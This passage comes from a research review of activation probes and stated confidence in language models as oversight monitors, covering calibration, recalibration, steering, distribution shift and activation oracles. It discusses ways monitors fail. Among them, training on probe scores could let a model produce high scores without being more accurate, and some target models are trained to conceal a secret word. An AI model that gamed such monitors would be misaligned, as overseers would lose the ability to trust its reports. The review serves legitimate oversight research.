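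Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tried all 36 layers, three ways of combining tokens and seven stopping points in the reasoning. They chose a covariance probe at layer 21, close to the end of the reasoning. They appear to have compared the candidates on the test questions, which would slightly inflate the probe's result in the first row of the table.

| Test questions | ECE of the probe | ECE of stated confidence |
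|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training questions | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

The first row covers 3,020 responses, ten for each of 302 questions. The probe and stated confidence both had an AUROC of about 0.76, so they were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities were closer to the share of answers that were right. Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 but much too high above it. Answers with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right 44% of the time.

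On the Al Jazeera questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587. The probe was still better calibrated than stated confidence, but its ECE was three times as high as on the original source, and higher than the ECE of stated confidence on the original source. An overseer who relied on the original test would have expected much smaller calibration errors.

Probes that used only the prompt already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The ten responses to a question share the same prompt, so such a probe gives them all the same score. Much of the probes' AUROC therefore probably comes from separating easy questions from hard ones, not from recognising which responses to a question are right. One possible cue is whether the articles mention the correct answer. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. A probe that mostly detected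 a suitable answer in the articles would do well on this dataset but might fail on questions without articles. Comparing right and wrong responses to the same question would control for differences between questions, but the reported AUROC pools all the questions.

### Would recalibrating stated confidence be enough?

The probe learned from thousands of graded answers, while stated confidence went into the comparison as it was. The same grades could be used to correct it. One standard method, Platt scaling, replaces a stated confidence c with

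σ(a × log(c / (1 − c)) + b)

where σ is the logistic function and a and b are fitted to graded answers. Another, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases.

Replacing the forecasting model's stated confidences of 0.93 and 0.75 with about 0.70 and 0.44 would remove much of the overconfidence without access to activations. Because the two AUROCs were almost equal, the corrected score should be about as useful as the probe on questions from the same source. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues did not test this correction for forecasts, so the difference between 0.044 and 0.093 is not evidence that the probe used better information.

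One study trained probes on maths problems from the MATH dataset and tested them on problems from two competitions, AIME and AMC. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained with rewards for calibrated confidence, stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) after isotonic regression (0.125) than the probe (0.143). The probe ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, a score based on token probabilities. For the ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe did better on both measures, but it was compared only with token probabilities because this version had not stated its confidence.

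Other studies also found that recalibration removes most of the probes' advantage in ECE. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence after isotonic regression is competitive with a linear probe. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), four scores based on the model's outputs had ECEs between 0.016 and 0.037 after Platt scaling, lower than the linear probe's 0.072 and the nonlinear probe's 0.039. The linear probe still had the best Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). But it led only narrowly, with 0.184 against 0.187 for the best of the other scores.

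Recalibration cannot fix a poor ranking if it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. Platt scaling kept the order the same in all 22 combinations of small model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026).

A low ECE can hide this weakness, as Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, demonstrated. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and maths. They compared stated confidence, a probe, and agreement among ten sampled answers, and recalibrated all three. To separate calibration from ranking, they split the Brier score into parts:

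Brier score ≈ calibration error − resolution + q(1 − q)

Here q is the share of correct answers. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each confidence bin is from q, so it is zero for a score that gives every answer the same confidence.

| Score, on the same 842 questions | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
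| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The models were right on 28% of these questions, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.28 would have produced a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE because it stayed close to that average, but it was the least useful for choosing between answers. Agreement was the most useful, but it requires generating ten answers, which takes about ten times as much compute as generating one.

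Stated confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. They asked for a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, or a choice between answering and passing. Correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of at least 90. An overseer who changed the wording of the request could get a very different ranking.

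### When the stated number hardly varies

Recalibration has the least information to use when a model gives almost every answer the same confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model answered 57% correctly but gave close to the maximum confidence on 98%. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. Linear probes had AUROCs from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on layer and position, and the best probe used a middle layer at the end of the answer.

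The entropy of the model's first-token probabilities, which needs no trained probe, reached 0.701, so part of the missing information was available in the outputs. Cacioli also reports 0.999 for a score that counts how many of ten sampled answers were correct, but an overseer would need the right answer to calculate it.

The table gives AUROCs from larger models. The first two rows come from Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues and the others from Xu and colleagues.

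| Model | Task | Stated confidence | Probe or estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Forecasting | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Forecasting | 0.691 | 0.783 |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.596 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3-8B | Maths | 0.625 | 0.862 |

Some of the GLM models' reasoning already contained a draft answer or a probability, which could have helped the probes. On responses without either, the probe's lead over stated confidence was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, and the interval included zero.

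Xu and colleagues trained the stated confidence as well, which made it harder to beat. Their reinforcement learning gave each response a reward of z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A separate estimator, a second full copy of the language model trained to output one number, still ranked answers much better than the stated confidence did. This result shows how much a large network can learn about correctness from a written response, but it does not show that a small probe could find the same information in the original model's activations.

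Too much training worsened the estimator's Brier score on new tasks from 0.184 to 0.258. Xu and colleagues suggest that such overfitting explains why some earlier studies found stated confidence superior. The estimator also had no advantage over stated confidence when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths and tested it on other subjects, where both methods had an AUROC of 0.616.

Models that state their confidence poorly can improve considerably with training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training reduced the gap between average confidence and accuracy in Llama-3-8B from 52 percentage points to 4.5. Cacioli trained Gemma on targets based on how often it answered each question correctly, which raised its AUROC to 0.774. This result came from an exploratory analysis, done after the preregistered version had failed. The training also lowered the model's accuracy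 from 57% to 50%, and afterwards nearly all its confidence statements were either 5% or 95%.

### Before and after the solution

An overseer might want to know how reliable an answer will be before the model generates it. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2027) asked models how likely they were to succeed, had them answer, and then asked how likely the answer was to be right. Kale trained linear probes on activations from before and after the answer in five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The table compares the best probes with stated confidence.

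| Task | AUROC, before | ECE, before | AUROC, after | ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | +0.11 | −0.18 | +0.10 | −0.17 |
| Logic | +0.09 | −0.20 | +0.15 | −0.18 |
| Maths | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.07 | −0.06 |

The probes did better everywhere, but they gained little in maths. Part of their lower ECE may also come from the choice of questions. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a dataset. A probe can learn the new proportion from its training data, but the language model gets no information about it. If a model was right on 90% of the original questions and always stated 90%, its confidence would look 25 points too high on the selected questions. AUROC does not depend on this proportion, so the differences in AUROC are better evidence.

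Probes worked better after the answer than before it. To get some of this benefit earlier, Kale trained a new probe to predict the later probe's output from the activations before the answer. On factual questions, the AUROC was 0.696 for an ordinary probe before the answer, 0.731 for the new probe and 0.756 for the probe after the answer. In maths, the figures were lower, at 0.634, 0.652 and 0.668. Waiting for the answer took more than twice as much computation. The new probes worked on other datasets of the same kind, but much less well in a different domain.

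Kale also tested stated confidence in two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In maths, the average AUROC of their stated confidence rose from 0.61 before the solution to 0.77 after it, compared with a rise from 0.59 to 0.62 for the open models. The commercial models' activations are not public, so Kale could not test whether probes would still have outperformed stated confidence. Probes may add less to stated confidence in stronger models.

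### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A model's stated confidence might be inaccurate because its activations contain no better information about whether its answer is correct, or because the stated number depends on other features. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on maths, general knowledge and trivia.

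Miao and Ungar had the models answer each question 50 times, so their first probe could predict the share of right answers instead of a single outcome. A second probe predicted the confidence a model stated when it only had to rate its chances of answering correctly. Both probes were linear. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions, and the second up to 85%. Their weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have well-calibrated information about their accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence.

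Perpendicular weights are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. If two activations always rise and fall together, one probe could use only the first and another only the second, and their weights would be perpendicular even though their outputs were identical. Random vectors with thousands of entries are also almost perpendicular, so we should expect a cosine near zero between any two probes that happen to rely on different activations. Miao and Ungar compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found that these too were about as far apart as random sets. A more direct test is to measure how closely the two probes' outputs agree from question to question.

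The relationship between confidence and accuracy in the activations changed with the prompt. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between high and low stated confidence, and between high and low accuracy. When the models only rated their confidence, the cosine similarity between these two directions reached +0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". However, the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the wording of the request may explain the change. In either case, an overseer could not assume that a direction found with one prompt has the same meaning with another.

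### The path across layers

Most probes use activations from one layer. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how the residual stream changes from layer to layer. In each layer, a component called the MLP adds a vector m to the stream. One feature is the cosine of the angle between m and s, the sum of the vectors from earlier layers. It is positive when the layer reinforces the earlier ones and negative when it opposes them. Another feature is the length of the sum of all the vectors divided by the sum of their lengths. It equals one if the vectors all point in the same direction and is close to zero if they cancel out.

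The researchers calculated eleven such features for every layer and combined them with the softmax probability of the chosen answer in a logistic probe. They tested nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five multiple-choice tasks. They compared the probe with the softmax probability alone, not with stated confidence.

They measured success by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, one ranks the answers by confidence, finds the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averages these rates. If one of four answers is wrong and it ranks last, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is about 6%. If it ranks third, they are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is about 15%.

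The probe had a lower AURC than the softmax probability in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task, but the size of the gain varied widely. In the five cases where the softmax probability did worst, with an AURC above 40%, the probe's AURC was 11 to 22 percentage points lower. On CosmosQA, a reading comprehension task where the softmax probability already worked well, the probe's AURC ranged from 0.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher.

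The path features are easier to interpret than raw activations but can lose information. When Llama-3.1-8B judged summaries, the AURC was 42% for the softmax probability, 21% for the path features and 13% for a probe on the full activations. Eusebi and colleagues fitted a new probe for every model and task. In preliminary tests on a task left out of training, the probes beat the softmax probability in only some cases.

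### What the probes are trained to predict

A correctness probe is trained directly on the outcome it predicts, unlike the decoders for visual cortex. This makes it more convenient for an overseer, but its success is weaker evidence that the network represents uncertainty.

Some probes have other targets, which affects what a high score means. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated

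H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If seven answers were Vienna, two Graz and one Linz, H would be about 0.80 nats. The probes had to predict from the prompt's activations whether H would be above the median for that model and task.

Semantic entropy resembles the spread of a distribution over answers more closely than correctness does, but the distribution describes what the model would write. If all ten answers named the same wrong city, H would be zero, so a perfect semantic entropy probe would indicate complete consistency even though a perfect correctness probe would give a low chance of being right.

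The wording of a question, such as an obscure name, can also reveal much of what these probes predict. On factual questions, the probes passed an AUROC of 0.65 after about 7% of the network's layers on average. But in 9 of 11 cases, a simple classifier that used only the words in the prompt did at least as well as the probe at that depth. At its best layer, the probe beat the classifier in all 11 cases, by 0.04 to 0.13, although picking the best of 21 depths favours the probe. On school arithmetic problems, the words alone were much less informative, and the probes needed 30% to 60% of the layers to pass 0.65.

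In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict human uncertainty, measured by how much people disagreed on general knowledge questions and how long they took to answer. In models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, activations predicted these measures better than output probabilities did. Such a probe could identify questions that people find hard, but it could miss a model's errors on questions where people are confident. The researchers also found that instruction tuning made the models' output probabilities less well calibrated.

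In these studies, the closest equivalent to a posterior over answers comes from a model's outputs. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues made a larger forecasting model with 32 billion parameters answer without reasoning, and calculated the probabilities of its eight most likely answers. They divided the questions into thirds by the entropy of this distribution. When the model was allowed to reason, it correctly answered 56% of the questions in the lowest-entropy third, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the highest. Unlike a correctness probe, this distribution shows which alternatives the model might give, but its probabilities would still need to be checked against graded answers.

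## From probe to oversight monitor: causal use, changed conditions and training pressure

Most of those probes were tested on questions much like their training questions, using the same model. An overseer would use a probe on new topics and on updated versions of the model, usually without knowing the right answers. The overseer therefore needs evidence that a score of 0.9 will still mean the same thing under those conditions. It also helps to know whether the model's behaviour depends on the information the probe decodes.

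### Decoding, steering and natural use

A signal is decodable if a probe can predict correctness from it. Steering works if changing the activations in some direction changes the model's behaviour. Natural use requires that the signal's ordinary variation from one question to the next affects that behaviour. Decoding and steering don't establish natural use, because a probe can decode a signal that the model never uses, and steering can succeed with a change that would never occur naturally, or by altering something else that lies in the same direction.

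Early causal evidence concerned confidence in the next token. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer. These neurons add large vectors to the residual stream in directions that have almost no direct effect on any token's score. The added vectors increase the stream's norm, so the final layer normalisation scales the stream down more, which brings the token scores closer together. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. Halving the scores lowers this to 0.73, but the first token is still the more likely one.

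To test this, the researchers fixed individual neurons in GPT-2 Small at their average activation, which removes only their ordinary variation. They did this once while letting the normalisation scale change and once while holding it constant. Holding it constant removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. This is good evidence of natural use, but only for uncertainty about the next token, and a model can be sure of the next word in a false statement.

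In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters to predict from a question how often the model would answer it correctly in 32 attempts. They then erased the subject of a question, such as a person's name, and restored the original activations at one location at a time. They predicted that each restoration would bring the probe's score back toward normal by the same fraction as the probability of the right answer. This rule explained more than 60% of the variance for most models. The probe's score and the answer therefore depend largely on the same parts of the network.

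That result makes it unlikely that the models compute their uncertainty in a separate place. It does not show that the answer depends on the probe's signal, because losing the person's name would disturb both. Switching off whole components gave a weaker match (median R² of 0.33), and some of those interventions damaged the model's language in general.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested abstention, which ought to depend on confidence, by giving models multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. In Gemma 3 27B, they calculated the difference in activations between confident and unconfident trials, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed hardest towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when pushed hardest towards high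 confidence.

However, they had defined confidence in these trials as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. The direction therefore already included the tendency to abstain, so it is not surprising that moving along it changed abstention. The same problem affects their finding that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence, since their measure of that shift included the probability of abstaining.

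Their evidence on natural use comes from unsteered models. GPT-4o's token probabilities, measured before abstaining was an option, predicted when it would later abstain much better than question difficulty or topic did. But GPT-4o used this information inefficiently. It abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. The token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so if GPT-4o had answered only the 43% of questions where they showed the most confidence, its accuracy should have been roughly 94%, assuming the scores of right and wrong answers were normally distributed.

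In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Yuan, Su and colleagues failed to improve maths answers by steering. Their best probe, on Qwen2.5-3B, predicted whether a written solution was wrong with an AUROC of 0.95, but only 0.80 in a separate analysis of 89 solutions. Removing the probe's direction from the activations changed answer accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Blending in activations from a correct solution reduced accuracy from 65% to zero. The researchers conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. The diagnostic claim is well supported, but it is less certain that the signal has no causal role. An equal mix of activations from two solutions is a state the model never normally reaches, and a model could use a warning signal to hedge or abstain without being able to correct its arithmetic.

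The signal also seems to be spread over many activations. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, used a sparse autoencoder to find 300 features associated with correctness or often active, and removed them one at a time. The average change in ECE was about 0.01 percentage points. By contrast, a nonlinear probe on the full activations improved both accuracy and calibration. For each option j in a multiple-choice question, it predicted the error in the model's probability,

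r_j = y_j − p_j

where y_j is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The method then added the predicted errors to the model's probabilities. Although Miao and colleagues call this steering, it changes the probabilities after the model has produced them and leaves the activations alone. It demonstrates that the activations contain information missing from the output, not that the model uses it.

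A monitor only has to predict errors, so whether the model itself normally uses the uncertainty signal may matter mainly when the model changes. Further training will probably preserve information that the model needs, but nothing would keep an unused signal in the same place in the activations.

### New topics, languages and models

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained a separate linear probe on each of many question sets, including trivia, science, maths and programming. Most probes beat chance on their own set but performed near chance on the others. The exceptions were mainly within a field, where probes often worked across different sets of maths problems or different sets of factual questions. Larger models did not give better probes across the range tested, 1 to 14 billion parameters. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models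 have several kinds of uncertainty, each with its own direction in the activations.

Their probes' weights were also nearly perpendicular, but this is weak evidence, as it was for accuracy and stated confidence. The failure on other sets is stronger evidence, but Cohen and colleagues measured it by the share of answers that a probe classified correctly with a fixed cut-off. If a new topic moved all the scores to one side of the cut-off, this share would fall to 50% on a balanced set even if the probe still ranked the answers perfectly.

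In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Xi, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-14B's answers to TriviaQA, using the activations between the model's reasoning and its answer. Something similar happened when they applied the probe unchanged to other questions.

| Test questions | Share right | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.948 |
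| EntityQuestions | 0.27 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 0.44 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA | 0.07 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.705 |
| MATH-500 | 0.94 | 0.045 | 0.398 | 0.864 |

The first four rows are factual questions. The EntityQuestions result is impressive because the probe's scores fell along with the model's accuracy, which dropped by almost two thirds. On SimpleQA, the ECE of 0.075 is about as large as the model's accuracy of 7%, so the probe's average score was probably about twice that accuracy.

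On maths, the probe still ranked the answers well, but its scores were far too low. The ECE and the model's accuracy imply that the average score was between about 0.55 and 0.66. That is below the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, even though the model was much more accurate on maths. An overseer who checked only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

The probes of Kale and of Sarfati and colleagues, described earlier, also became less reliable when the questions changed. *Shared Doubt* (2026) reports that a confidence probe works on languages absent from its training data, but least well on the most distant one. The method of Miao and colleagues did better, cutting ECE by 49% on average, without retraining, on four new sets of multiple-choice questions, including maths. A fixed list of options may make transfer easier. The gains were also smaller when the new task required a different kind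 of reasoning.

Model updates raise the same issue. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate confidence estimator at one stage of a model's training and applied it at others. In six such transfers, AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893 and ECE between 0.092 and 0.119. The estimator was less reliable on models that had undergone a long period of different training.

Evidence from larger models is thin. Yuan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.977 for Qwen2.5-72B, but they cross-validated on 100 problems and used the same problems to choose the layer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that a confidence probe was calibrated on new problems at both model sizes tested. These studies mostly concern questions with a checkable answer. Moving to an agent that works through a long task with tools would be a much bigger change,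 because the agent's early mistakes alter the situations it meets later.

### What a shifted scale costs an overseer

Suppose an overseer can accept an answer or pay $5 to have someone review it. A missed error costs $50, and reviewers catch every error. Accepting an answer with probability p of being right has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $50, so accepting is cheaper when

p > 1 − 5/50 = 0.90

If reviewers caught only 80% of errors, a review would be worth less, and the threshold would fall to 1 − 5/(0.8 × 50), or about 0.88.

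The next table applies the threshold of 0.90 to 1,000 answers, of which 13.8% are wrong. The three scores rank the answers in the same order and differ only in scale.

| Answers | Share right | Calibrated score | Overconfident score | Underconfident score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Answers reviewed | | 400 | 100 | 1,000 |
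| Errors missed | | 18 | 78 | 0 |
| Total cost | | $2,900 | $4,400 | $5,000 |

Accepting every answer would cost $6,900. With the overconfident score, the overseer loses more than a third of the possible saving. With the underconfident one, the overseer reviews every answer, as might happen with the TriviaQA probe on maths. A threshold of 0.95 would fully correct the overconfident score, but the overseer would need graded answers to find it.

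The overseer therefore has to review some accepted answers too. A random sample of 100 from the 900 answers accepted with the overconfident score would contain about nine errors, while the scores predict three. This check costs $500 and would usually reveal the overconfidence. It has to be repeated when the topics or the model change.

### When the evidence itself is wrong

An oversight monitor would miss some errors even with a calibrated probe. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four orders. They grouped the questions by whether the model's usual answer changed with the order.

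| Model's usual answer | Share right | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every order, right | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Changes with the order | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Same in every order, wrong | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The probe clearly improved on the model's stated confidence when the model was guessing. But when the model consistently chose the same wrong option, the probe still gave that option about a two-in-three chance of being right.

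A well-calibrated probe can still produce this result. If it gives 100 answers a score of 0.9, about ten of them will be wrong, and the average score of those ten will be 0.9. Across all the multiple-choice questions, the probe's ECE was only 0.03. The problem is that a probe relies on the model's evidence. If the training text contained a popular misconception, the activations may be much the same as for a well-known fact, and then no decoder could tell the two apart.

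Teplica and colleagues also saw that, on individual questions where the probe was confidently wrong, its score sometimes seemed to follow the path through the network that produced the model's incorrect answer. To catch such errors, an overseer needs evidence from outside the model, such as a document, a calculation or a person who knows the subject.

### Activation oracles need calibration too

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. In principle, an overseer could ask it anything without training a new probe for each question, but its answers can also be wrong. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested how well one can tell when to believe them.

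They used target models trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle received activations from ten token positions, added to its own activations as

r + ‖r‖ × h/‖h‖

where r is the oracle's vector and h the target's. Only the direction of h enters, at the length of r. The oracle then had to name the word. There were 20 possible words, so without the activations no method could have been right more than 5% of the time. The table shows the results for an oracle made from Qwen3.6-27B, with 6,000 samples per method.

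| Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle writes | 0.23 | 0.753 | 0.404 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.23 | 0.069 | 0.778 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.23 | 0.131 | 0.835 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.23 | 0.147 | 0.851 |
| Scoring all 20 candidate words | 0.53 | 0.080 | 0.936 |

The confidence number that this oracle wrote was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, as were those of the three other oracles, with AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.53. For one secret word, "blue", the oracle wrote 100% after both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement among repeated answers was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

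Scoring the candidates more than doubled accuracy, so the oracle had information that was missing from its free answers. Those answers were often a generic word such as "secret". However, an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no list of candidates to score. In that case, relying on agreement among answers works better, and in this task five known secret words were enough to tune how randomly the oracle samples.

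The experiment measured confidence in a description of the activations, not the target model's own uncertainty. If an oracle's output described the target as 70% confident in an answer, an overseer would need to know how reliable that description was and, separately, whether the target was right 70% of the time in such cases.

### Turning probe scores into stated confidence

Because many users have no access to activations, Xi and colleagues used their probe to train a model to state its confidence more accurately. They sampled 20 responses to each training question, scored them with the probe, and replaced each response's stated confidence with its score. In one response, the model named York as the first British European City of Culture with a confidence of 85, but the correct answer is Glasgow. The probe scored this response 0.665, so they changed the 85 to 66. They then used another model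 to filter out responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number, and trained a base version of the model on the rest.

On the three factual question sets outside TriviaQA, the average ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Recalibrating the original model's statements on TriviaQA reduced ECE only to 0.274.

For comparison, Xi and colleagues also trained a model on how often the original had answered each question correctly. This target was closer to the true accuracy than the probe's score was, but the resulting ECE was 0.227, twice that of the model trained on the probe's score. They suggest that the probe's score contains only what the activations encode, so a model can learn to reproduce it, while the rest of the variation in accuracy has to be memorised question by question. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but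 do not prove it.

The trained confidence is clearly better for users than the original, but an overseer loses a possible check. Suppose an answer starts with even odds of being right, and the probe and the stated confidence each favour it by 4:1. If their errors were independent, the combined odds would be 16:1, a probability of 0.94. If the stated confidence only repeats the probe, the odds stay at 4:1, or 0.80. After training on probe scores, the second case is probably closer to the truth. On TriviaQA, the trained model's confidence correlated at 0.91 with the probe's scores, and on the consistently wrong multiple-choice answers it averaged 0.69, almost the same as the probe's 0.67.

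Training also changes the activations, so the old probe may no longer fit. An overseer could train a new probe on the new model and use held-out graded answers to test whether it helps predict correctness beyond the model's stated confidence. If training instead rewarded high probe scores, a model could learn to produce them without becoming more accurate.

### A proposal for testing language models

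The neuroscience experiments suggest three further tests. These are proposals, and nobody appears to have run all three on a language model.

Applying the shuffle that Walker, Cotton and colleagues used on monkey V1 to a language model would require many responses to the same question. Suppose a model answers "Graz" 30 times, each time after slightly different reasoning. A probe trained only to predict correctness gives each response a score, and the model then gets a chance to withdraw its answer. The experimenter predicts the withdrawals from the scores, then repeats the prediction after shuffling the scores among the 30 responses. Since the question and answer are always the same, the topic or its difficulty could not explain a better prediction from the unshuffled scores. Hedging in the written reasoning could still explain it, so the comparison should include a classifier that uses only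 the text.

Existing results suggest that a shuffle within questions would have a small effect. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong responses to the same question, their probe on Qwen3-14B had an AUROC of 0.65, and counting how often each answer occurred gave 0.64. Choosing the response with the highest probe score was about as good as majority voting. With 12 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B, Yuan and colleagues found that choosing by probe score was right 62% of the time, compared with 75% for majority voting. Both probes mostly separated easy questions from hard ones, so detecting the effect of a shuffle within questions would require a large number of responses.

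A test with a changed prior could use the design of Kuo and Walker. A long prompt would describe inspections of machine parts, half of them defective in one context and a fifth in the other. It would then give a test result that is four times as likely for a defective part as for a sound one, so the correct probabilities of a defect are 0.80 and 0.50, as in the earlier example with tilted gratings. Comparing decoders would probably not work here, because a transformer's activations are likely to reveal the context.

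Experimenters can get around this by intervening, which is much harder in a monkey. They could copy the activations at the test result from the first context into the second. If those activations carry the posterior, the model's answer should move from 0.50 towards 0.80. If they carry only the likelihood and later layers add the prior, the answer should stay near 0.50. A probe that decodes a likelihood needs a simple correction whenever the base rate changes, which is to add the change in the prior's log-odds to the log-odds of the probe's score. Here that change is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, which turns a score of 0.80 into 0.50.

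Kalburge and Lengyel's minimality test should target a part of the residual stream where experimenters can change whether the model abstains by altering the activations. The whole stream is unsuitable, for the reason given earlier. The input probe would try to recover irrelevant details, such as the question's topic or length. An untrained network and artificial activations calculated from the posterior alone would serve as benchmarks. The test needs tasks with a known posterior, like the one with the machine parts.

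If the details were hard to recover, questions on different topics with the same chance of a right answer would produce nearly the same activity, and a probe trained on one topic should work on another. Cohen and colleagues' probes were dataset-specific, which makes this outcome seem unlikely for current models, but those probes used the whole stream. Experimenters could also swap the activity between two questions. The swap should leave the abstention rates unchanged if the two posteriors are equal, and exchange the rates if the posteriors are 0.9 and 0.5. An exchange would be direct evidence that the model uses the signal at its natural strength.
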